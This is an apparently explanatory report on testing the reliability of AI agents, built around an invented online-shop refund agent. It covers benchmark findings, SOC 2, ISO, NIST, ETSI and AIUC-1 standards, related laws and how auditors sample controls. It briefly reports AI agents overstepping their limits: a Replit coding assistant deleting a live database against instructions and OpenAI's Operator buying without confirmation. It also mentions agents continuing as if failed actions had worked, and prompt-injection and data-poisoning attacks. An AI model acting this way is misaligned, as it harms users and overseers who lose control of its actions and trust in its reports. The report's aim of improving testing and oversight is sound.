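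Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of single attempts. It solved 241 of the 507 tasks (47.5 per cent) on all 20 attempts, and succeeded a little over a third of the time on the other 266. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have solved only about 0.03 per cent of tasks on all 20 attempts, so that calculation greatly underestimates the model's consistency. But a buyer who saw only the 66.5 per cent would not know that the model was dependable on about half of the tasks and failed some or all of the time on the rest.

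An average score can also hide a group of tasks that an agent repeatedly fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task in one group, and the same failures recurred on each attempt.

Errors that are correlated across customers pose a different danger. At 1,000 emails a day and a 1 per cent error rate, independent errors produce about ten mistakes a day and exceed 20 roughly once in two years. If the errors share a cause, such as a bad model update, the system could have the same average but make no mistakes for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The shop can absorb ten mistakes in a day, but a thousand may empty the refund account before anyone notices. The payment ceiling from the previous section limits that loss, whether it results from fraud or a fault.

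### Measuring how an agent behaves

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | A question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action, in their order, and in cost | Do identical returns get identical decisions? |
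| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes of data format, and rewording | Does "send my money back" work as well as "I'd like a refund"? |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results, whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score that combines the two | When the agent reports that it is sure, is it usually right? |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breaches do | Does it ever refund more than the customer paid? |

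The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent can still have a high average.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness in its choice of words. Results still varied, and the team points to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. A vendor therefore can't make an agent consistent just by turning off this randomness.

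Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This makes auditing harder even when the outcome is right, because no single record shows how the agent normally does the job. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

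The two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, and the researchers used only one arrangement of tools and instructions for each. They also relied on another language model to judge safety. Still, the detailed results are useful to anyone choosing which tests to run.

### Tests before each release

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The vendor keeps several hundred past requests with the correct decisions and runs them on every new version of the agent. One run per request is too few, because an agent may pass by luck. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none. A request that moves from "every run" to "some runs" is an early sign of declining reliability, which the average success rate may hide.

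The same paper uses paired statistical tests, which compare two versions on the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 500 requests, only the new version gets 12 right and only the old version gets 30 right. If the versions were equally good, those 42 requests should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 100. The vendor should also read the 30 requests that only the old version gets right, because they may have something in common.

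Wrong answer keys distort the results of such tests. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. On a faulty task, an agent that answered correctly with high confidence could be marked wrong and look overconfident.

A perturbation test changes something that should make no difference. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, altered data formats (so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" under a differently named heading), and wrote five rewordings of each instruction. They scored each agent by dividing its accuracy after the change by its accuracy before.

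Most models handled faults and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search. This suggests that the refund vendor should spend more effort testing different customer phrasings than simulating crashes.

Tools still deserve attention, however, because Li and colleagues found that, on average, about 80 per cent of failed attempts in their test involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or a step whose conditions it had not met. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared accuracy with and without artificial faults, because Li and colleagues sorted failures that occurred without them, including those the agent caused. Many of the failed attempts also ended normally, after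 valid changes to the database. A vendor that counts only error messages would miss these failures, so its tests should check whether the right amount reached the right card.

### Confidence and escalation

An agent that detects when it is likely to be wrong can pass those cases to a person. Whether this works depends on two properties that people often confuse.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy over many cases. If it reports 80 per cent confidence on 100 requests, it should be right on about 80 of them. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher on the requests it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

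Escalation depends mostly on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence figures separate its mistakes from its correct decisions. Suppose the agent makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and staff have time to review the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence. If the figures are unrelated to whether a decision is correct, those 100 contain about three mistakes, and the other 27 go uncorrected. If the figures place 24 of the 30 mistakes among the 100, and staff correct them all, only six remain. Accuracy then rises from 97 per cent before review to 99.4 per cent after it, which meets the vendor's target with the same model and staff.

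Rabanser's team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration had improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A vendor should therefore check, on its own requests, that low-confidence answers are wrong more often before it relies on confidence ratings for safety. Fixed rules should also send some cases to a person whatever confidence the agent reports, such as any refund over £200 or any customer who asks for a human.

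AI systems need to be more reliable when humans are less involved. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

### After release

A good test result goes out of date as the model, the software around it and the customers change. Engineers call these changes drift. For example, if the shop starts selling coffee by subscription, customers will ask for refunds on half-used deliveries, a request that no test included.

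The vendor can run its regression tests every night, even when it hasn't released an update. If the scores fall, something in the model or the software has changed. These tests reuse past requests, so they can't detect a new kind of customer. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of live decisions each week. Monitoring software can track measures that need no human judgement, such as the share of emails the agent approves, the average refund, the number of tool calls per request and the share of cases the agent escalates. A jump in approvals from 60 to 75 per cent might mean that the agent has become too generous, or that a faulty batch of kettles has led to more valid claims, so someone has to investigate the cause.

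After an incident, the vendor should hold a blameless review. Staff write down what happened minute by minute, what each person knew at the time, and which safeguards failed. Nobody is punished for an honest mistake, because people who fear for their jobs leave out details that others need. Blaming the model is as unhelpful as blaming a clerk, so if an agent refunded the wrong order, reviewers should ask why the refund tool accepted an order that belonged to someone else. The review should end with specific changes and a regression test built from the incident.

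Rabanser's team also reviewed three public failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers conclude that their metrics could have exposed each weakness before release. They already knew the outcomes when they chose the metrics, so the review shows what to test for but gives little idea of how many failures such tests would catch in advance.

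### Do more capable models become reliable anyway?

Some people argue that these practices are needed only temporarily, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that never makes mistakes is consistent by definition. The best-known evidence on this question comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Both horizons measure task difficulty by human time, and an agent usually finishes the tasks much faster than people do.

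Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the model's 80 per cent horizon was about three hours. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 therefore cuts the task length to about a fifth, or less. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

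The formula for the curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling, is:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With horizons of 16 hours and three hours, β is roughly 0.8. If the same curve held at 99 per cent, the success rate that the refund vendor promises, the horizon would be only a few minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation is only a rough guide to how much requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon.

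Even the 80 per cent figures depend on the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR's analyst recalculated the results as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves give recent 80 per cent figures that are up to double the originals.

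An independent reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and METR ignores this variation. METR staff replied that their curve already accounts for the variation because they fit it to all tasks of each length together. The author then withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of typical difficulty, but did not accept that it gives the right answer for a random task. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. These estimates differ too much for anyone to rely on the exact length of the horizons.

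METR's 80 per cent horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. The longest was an hour and a half in April 2026, and Mythos Preview roughly doubled it. METR changed its tasks and method over this period, but those changes are too small to explain a twelvefold rise. It also finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates. More capable models therefore succeed more dependably on a task of fixed length, although the gap between the two horizons hasn't closed.

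These horizons are mostly for programming tasks. In work that METR (2026) cites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by sight. The business tasks of Li and colleagues are closer to the refund agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32 per cent of single attempts on those tasks, so it can't have solved more than 32 per cent of them on every one of 20 attempts. Opus 5, a more capable model, was clearly more reliable and solved 47.5 per cent on all 20 attempts.

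Rabanser's team found so little improvement partly because of how it scores consistency. For each task, it calculates (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore loses consistency points, even though its users are better off. The robustness scores cannot exceed 1, and several models had almost reached that limit on two of the three tests. Scores on these measures can therefore stay flat even when customers are getting better results.

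Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The business tasks show at least that averages can hide the size of the gap between two models. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 per cent of single attempts, about nine points below its rival Opus 5. It solved 17.6 per cent of the tasks on all 20 attempts, about 30 points lower than Opus 5. A vendor that compared the two on average accuracy would see only the nine-point gap, and would have to run each task many times to find the larger one.

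## Which standards and laws do reviewers test against?

The shop has to take the refund vendor's word that it follows the practices described so far until a reviewer checks the work against published criteria. The choice of criteria matters because a vendor can pass one review and fall far short of passing another. Most criteria cover how the company manages things like passwords, staff and suppliers. A smaller group covers attacks on AI systems. AIUC-1, a standard from 2025, is unusual because it requires an outside party to test the agent before the vendor gets a certificate. Laws add further criteria, mostly for systems that could do more harm than a refund agent.

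### Standards for companies

Large companies often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy an online service. The report contains a licensed accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, although vendors often incorrectly advertise it as a certificate. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, publishes the criteria for judging those controls.

SOC 2 replaced a report that buyers had misused. Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, explains that the AICPA created the older report, SAS 70, in 1992 for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Buyers began to treat it as proof of security, even though each vendor chose which controls the auditor would examine. SOC 2 introduced common criteria in five categories:

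- security: the vendor protects the system against unauthorised access and damage;
- availability: customers can use the system as the vendor has promised;
- processing integrity: the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised;
- confidentiality: the vendor protects information that it has agreed to keep secret;
- privacy: the vendor handles personal information properly.

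Security is the only compulsory category in SOC 2. A vendor can leave out availability and processing integrity, which make up the reliability part. Under availability, the accountant examines whether the vendor plans its capacity, makes backups and tests its recovery plan. Processing integrity is the category closest to the refund vendor's promise to settle 99 of every 100 genuine requests correctly.

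A shop that sees "SOC 2" on a website therefore has to open the report and check its scope. For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only security. As a Type I report, it concerns the design of controls on one date, 1 August 2025. A Type II report also covers how well controls worked over a period. METR's scope may be all a research organisation needs, but a report on the refund vendor with the same scope would give the shop no evidence about the ten-minute promise.

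METR's accountant asked whether the controls would give reasonable assurance that METR could meet its own "service commitments and system requirements", so a company's promises are part of the test. If the refund vendor's contract promises a reply within ten minutes, an accountant can look for controls that make this likely, but there is much less to check if the contract promises only "reasonable efforts".

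Suppliers' controls may also go untested. METR rents its computers from Amazon Web Services, which the report lists as a subservice organisation. A report on the vendor would list the developer of the refund agent's model in the same way. In the most common arrangement, the accountant lists the controls that the supplier is supposed to have but does not test them, so the shop would also need the developer's SOC 2 report.

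Zeltser's main criticism is that the vendor still decides which systems the report covers and which accountant writes it. The refund vendor could include its customer database and leave out the agent. It could also hire an accountant known for quick, easy examinations, and such accountants tend to win repeat business. The AICPA has responded by listing common deficiencies and by requiring accountants to check SOC work when they review each other's firms.

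The accountant accepts policies, settings, records and interviews as evidence, and does not have to send the agent a single email.

The AICPA now proposes to bring AI into the criteria. Targeted News Service carries the opening of its announcement of 28 October 2026, which invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. The draft would also merge overlapping criteria and drop some that are no longer needed, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Its new AI material covers:

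- governance of AI, and the risks of automated decisions;
- monitoring of models;
- manipulation of prompts, and poisoning of data;
- management of training data;
- disclosure that AI produced an output.

Several of these fit the refund agent. Prompt manipulation would include the fraudster's trick email, and data poisoning would include the dishonest contractor's 200 examples. But the draft adds them as "points of focus", considerations that help the vendor and the accountant interpret a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point of focus as long as they meet the criterion in all material respects. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a vendor could receive a favourable report without a specific defence against prompt injection, so a buyer would still have to read which controls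 the accountant examined.

If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports a separate consultation, announced in November, on how companies describe the system under review. This consultation may matter just as much to AI buyers, because the description determines whether the review covers the agent.

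Outside the US, customers more often ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Its current edition dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company has to decide which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assess the risks to its information, choose controls and keep checking whether they work. It also records which of the 93 controls listed in an annex it uses and justifies each omission.

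The standard treats availability as part of security, so its controls include backups, spare capacity and preparation for disruption. It largely doesn't cover whether the agent makes correct refund decisions. The annex has no control specifically for prompt injection, although a careful vendor would include it in the risk assessment. A certification body inspects documents, interviews staff and samples records, but it does not have to attack the AI system or measure its accuracy. It normally issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a smaller check.

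ISO and IEC applied the same approach to AI in ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and consider how they could affect individuals and society. The standard's 38 listed controls include records of where data came from, tests before release, monitoring in use, event logs and a clear division of duties with suppliers. These cover much of what keeps the refund agent reliable, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy. Suppose the vendor requires 90 per cent accuracy for release and has recorded at least 91 for every version. It has followed its own rule and may satisfy the auditor on that point, even though it promised the shop 99 per cent.

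An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also cover a company with dozens of AI systems, and the certifier examines only some of the records about them in detail. The certificate is therefore much better evidence of how the company manages AI than it is evidence about any one agent.

### Security criteria written for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest. Under "measure", an organisation should test its system for both, record the results, and state how far they apply beyond the test conditions.

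NIST's framework is flexible because it has to suit organizations as different as a hospital and a small shop. It has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate, so a vendor that declares itself "aligned with NIST" is making a first-party claim. A reviewer can still use the framework as criteria if the parties first agree on exact thresholds and tests. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it specified concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change rather than security or reliability.

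In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of more specific guidance, its Cyber AI Profile. The profile explains how each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as "the organisation knows which hardware and software it has", applies to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The refund vendor mainly needs the part on securing AI systems. Following it would mean, for example, including models and datasets in the vendor's inventory.

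The control overlays are closer to a checklist. NIST has a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, which US government agencies must draw on. An overlay selects the controls that fit one kind of system and adapts their wording. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would suit the refund vendor best. NIST has issued this guidance in stages and changes drafts after public comment, so a reviewer who uses the profile or an overlay should state its version and date.

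ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, is further along with its baseline security requirements for AI. They are based on a UK government code of practice from January 2025. ETSI published them as a technical specification that spring and made them a full European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of the year. The standard's 13 principles apply from an AI system's design to its retirement and cover staff training, threat modelling, suppliers, documentation of data and prompts, testing, monitoring, and secure disposal of models and data.

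ETSI assigns duties to different parties, which helps when several companies share a product. The vendor would count as a developer, and the shop would probably count as a system operator. Developers must test systems for security before release, and operators must also test them before deployment. The standard recommends but does not require independent testers with relevant skills.

EN 304 223 mentions drift and recommends that operators look for changes in behaviour that may affect security. It doesn't set criteria for ordinary accuracy or reply times, so a vendor could meet it in full with an agent that is hard to attack but often misreads the returns policy.

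### AIUC-1 and the insurance question

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for individual AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in the standard.

Before AIUC issues a certificate, an accredited audit firm examines how the agent is built and run, and AIUC tests it by attacking it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, describes the auditor's evidence as the code in use, its configuration and its logs. BSI, a British standards and certification company, assesses policies, processes and other operational controls. AIUC then runs its technical tests, which involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC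 repeats these tests every quarter between annual audits.

For the refund agent, the most useful requirements concern what the agent can do when someone misleads it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists limits on the data an agent can reach, based on its task and the user's role, and safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, says the standard's security part includes tests against prompt injection. The reliability part covers hallucinations, in which a model states something false as fact (such as an invented "60-day holiday returns policy"), and unauthorised tool calls (such as a second refund on one order).

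An agent can avoid these serious failures and still be unreliable. It might reject valid claims because it misreads dates, or take three hours to reply in December. The shop would need separate evidence for the 99 per cent and ten-minute promises.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate in 2026 for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews its staff by voice and collects their expertise. CFO Dive reports that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it had evidence about both its management of AI and one particular agent. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in the US, said that certification does not eliminate risk and that not every agent needs it. She would match the amount of testing to an agent's authority, its access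 and the harm it could do. By that measure, the refund agent, which can pay out money, needs more testing than an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the partners call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

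Using SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together makes sense for the refund agent. SOC 2 could show whether the vendor removes a former employee's access, and AIUC-1 could show whether a trick email can get the agent to pay out money. Using only one would leave an easy route to theft untested. Even the joint review may miss problems with availability and processing integrity if the vendor leaves them out of its SOC 2 report.

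AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents, which people can see as a strength or a conflict of interest.

One argument for linking testing to insurance is that an insurer loses money when it approves a dangerous agent. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents the link to insurance through Lloyd's of London as giving the tester "skin in the game". An ordinary auditor gets the same fee whether or not the client suffers a loss, although a scandal or lawsuit may cost the auditor money later. In an invented example, an insurer charges £10,000 a year to cover an agent, and a serious failure costs £500,000. If one certified agent in 100 fails each year, the expected claim is £5,000 per policy and the insurer makes money. If careless testing raises that to four in 100, the expected claim is £20,000 and the insurer loses an average of £10,000 a year on each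 policy.

The first argument against is that AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. In the ISO system, most of these roles belong to separate organisations, so each can find fault with the others. AIUC has a commercial reason to want many companies to pass, since every company with a certified agent is a possible insurance customer. An auditor that wants to keep its accreditation may also hesitate to criticise AIUC's tests.

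How strongly insurance encourages careful testing depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC bears most of the losses, the calculation above applies to it. If other insurers at Lloyd's bear them and AIUC earns a commission, AIUC doesn't lose money directly when an agent fails, though insurers would eventually stop working with a poor tester. An insurer can protect itself without improving the agent, by raising its price or excluding prompt injection from the policy. It also has little financial reason to care about failures that never lead to a claim, such as when an agent wrongly refuses a customer £40 and the customer gives up.

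Before relying on the insurance, a shop can ask which company pays claims, which losses the policy excludes, and what the maximum payout is. A high maximum payout with few exclusions would be better evidence that someone trusts the tests than a policy alone.

### Laws and pledges

The EU AI Act sets the most direct legal requirements for both security and reliability. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The law suggests doing this with backups and other redundancy. Providers must also address attacks such as data poisoning, inputs designed to fool a model, and theft of confidential information.

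The Act requires technical documentation and testing against measures that the provider defined in advance. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider can do the testing itself. Outside bodies have a larger role for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need external approval, such as many medical devices. The word "appropriate" is imprecise, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make it more exact.

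A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Refund decisions in an online shop are not on the high-risk list, so for the refund agent the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Article 15 would apply if the vendor adapted the agent to screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

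The rented model has its own rules. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer that follows the chapter must specify which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. It must also evaluate the model for severe risks, generally with help from independent outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office.

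The shop benefits indirectly from better protection of the model's weights, but the chapter is about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The chapter sets no criteria for how often a model should read a receipt correctly.

Some US states have addressed outside review in legislation. Illinois SB 315, for example, provides for developers of the most capable models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An annual outside audit would give more assurance than a company's own report, but a model can change many times between audits.

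Two California bills deal with who may act as a reviewer. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The defence would make certificates more attractive, but it would also make a mistaken certificate more harmful, because an injured customer might find it harder to win compensation. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. It regulated the auditors' conduct and independence but did not set standards for how secure or accurate a system should be.

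Government examiners also review how companies use AI. On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining generative AI and agents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists its six parts as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. If a bank used an agent like the shop's to refund card fees, an examiner might ask whether the bank had tested the controls, could reconstruct the agent's important actions from records, and could suspend the agent or reverse a harmful payment. The framework adds no new legal requirements, but it gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask.

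Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies would use internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The pledge to hire an auditor does not settle what the auditor will test or against which criteria.

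### What each would give the shop

The table assumes that the vendor, or the model's developer where relevant, passes the review or keeps the promise.

| Criteria | What it covers for the refund agent | What it omits | Who tests the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Access, monitoring and incident handling; uptime and correct processing if the vendor includes them | Whether a trick email works; a minimum accuracy | Nobody has to |
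| ISO/IEC 27001 | The vendor's handling of security risks, including backups and capacity | Correct refund decisions | Nobody has to |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's rules for testing and monitoring its AI | Whether those rules match the 99 per cent promise | The vendor |
| NIST framework and draft AI guidance | Questions to ask about security and reliability | A pass mark or certificate | Whoever adopts it |
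| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security from design to retirement | Ordinary accuracy and reply times | The vendor and the shop, ideally with outsiders |
| AIUC-1 | Prompt injection, invented answers and unauthorised refunds | The 99 per cent and ten-minute promises | AIUC, every quarter |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing, unless the agent moves to a high-risk use | The refund agent as it stands | Usually the provider |
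| EU code, security chapter | Theft and severe misuse of the rented model | The vendor's instructions and tools | The developer and outside evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside audit of the model's developer | The vendor and its agent | Depends on the audit |
| White House Accord | A promise of controls and an auditor at six large companies | The vendor and its agent; legal enforcement | Depends on each company |

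## How do auditors check that controls work?

After the vendor and its accountant agree on criteria, the accountant has to find out what the vendor's staff and software do. In this invented example, which follows the usual steps of a SOC 2 examination, she examines the refund vendor's controls from 1 January to 30 June.

### One audit from start to finish

The audit starts with agreeing on its scope. The vendor first proposes its office network and customer database, which are in good order, but the shop wants evidence about the agent. They agree to cover the agent, its instructions, the refund tool and everyone who can change any of these. The rented model is outside the scope, and the auditors have to state this in the report.

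Management then signs a written statement that describes the system and claims that its controls suited their purpose and worked throughout the six months. The auditor can't test a claim like "we check changes carefully", so the vendor instead states that before any new version goes live, 500 regression tests run on it and someone other than its author approves the results. The vendor also claims that a person approves every refund over £200 and that employees who leave lose their access within one working day.

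Next she assesses risk by asking what could make each claim false, how likely that is, and how much harm it would do. An untested version could mishandle hundreds of requests before anyone noticed, and engineers with a launch date have a reason to skip the tests. She therefore sets aside four days to check releases and an hour to check the office visitor log.

The auditor begins the fieldwork with interviews. The release engineer walks her through a recent release and describes the rule correctly. This is weak evidence that the rule is followed, since people often describe a rule correctly even when they don't follow it. She learns more by asking who can release a new version while the approver is on holiday. The engineer mentions an emergency route that skips the approval step.

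She also spends an afternoon observing the staff who approve large refunds. One employee opens the order record every time, and another reads only the agent's summary. People tend to follow rules more closely when an auditor is watching, so their usual practice is probably no better than what she saw.

To inspect the release records, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. The vendor keeps a spreadsheet of approved releases, but a version that skipped approval might not be on it, so she takes the list from the servers that run the agent. It has 40 entries. She picks 25 at random and looks for test results and an approval dated before each release. One version from May has neither. She then checks the remaining 15 and finds another, also from May.

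Records can be wrong, so the auditor repeats the control herself for a few releases, which is called re-performance. The vendor recorded 496 passes out of 500 for a version from March. She runs the same tests on that version and gets 494. The model's output is partly random, so a difference of two is not suspicious, but a result of 460 would have been. If the developer had withdrawn the model since March, she could not have repeated the test. She also asks a copy of the refund tool to pay twice for one order, and the tool rejects the request.

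The two May releases are exceptions, cases in which a control did not work as described. The deputy head of engineering used the emergency route both times because the approver was away. The vendor's nightly regression tests ran on both versions within hours and found no fault. A search of the payments also found no forbidden refunds on those days. The auditor records the exceptions and management's reply that emergency releases now need a second person.

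Finally, she decides whether the exceptions change her conclusion. Accountants can give a clean opinion, a qualified one (the controls worked except in a stated respect) or an adverse one, or decline to give one for lack of evidence. She concludes that the nightly tests made up for the two missed checks and gives a clean opinion, though another accountant might have qualified it. The exceptions are listed later in the report with the detailed test results, so a shop that reads only the opinion will miss them.

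### One date or a whole period

For a SOC 2 Type I report, the accountant checks whether the controls exist on a chosen date and whether they would work if people followed them. A rule that let engineers approve their own releases would fail, even if every engineer obeyed it. In a Type I report as of 30 June, the vendor's release rule would probably pass, and the accountant would not examine the two May releases.

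For a Type II report, the accountant has to sample records from the whole period the report covers, often six to twelve months. This makes the report much better evidence of whether the vendor follows its controls consistently, but the report also goes out of date. For example, a customer who reads it in December might learn only about January to June. Vendors often cover the gap with a first-party letter stating that nothing important has changed.

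The accountant aims for reasonable assurance in both Type I and Type II reports, so a Type I report is not a "limited" one. In a limited review of the vendor, she would mostly ask questions, compare figures from month to month and follow up anything odd. She might never have drawn a sample of releases, and would then have learned of the May exceptions only if the engineer had mentioned them. If the engineer had not, she could honestly have reported that nothing she found suggested the vendor's claims were wrong, although the claim about releases was false.

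### What a random sample can find

Suppose a control fails in a share d of cases. A case picked at random then shows a working control with probability 1 − d. If the picks are independent, all n of them show a working control with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The auditor therefore finds at least one failure with probability:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

When a control operates many times a day, auditors often test a sample of about 25 cases. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure with that sample size and with two larger ones.

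| Share of cases in which the control fails | 25 cases | 60 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 6% | 26% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs to test roughly 3/d cases, where d is the control's failure rate. That is about 60 cases if the control fails 5 per cent of the time and 300 if it fails 1 per cent of the time. A control that fails 11 per cent of the time will still show no failures in a sample of 25 about one time in 20.

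An auditor is more likely to find a failure when her sample covers a large part of a short list. Two of the vendor's 40 releases (5 per cent) were untested, and a sample of 25 had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would have been 72 per cent if she had drawn 25 releases from a very long list with the same failure rate.

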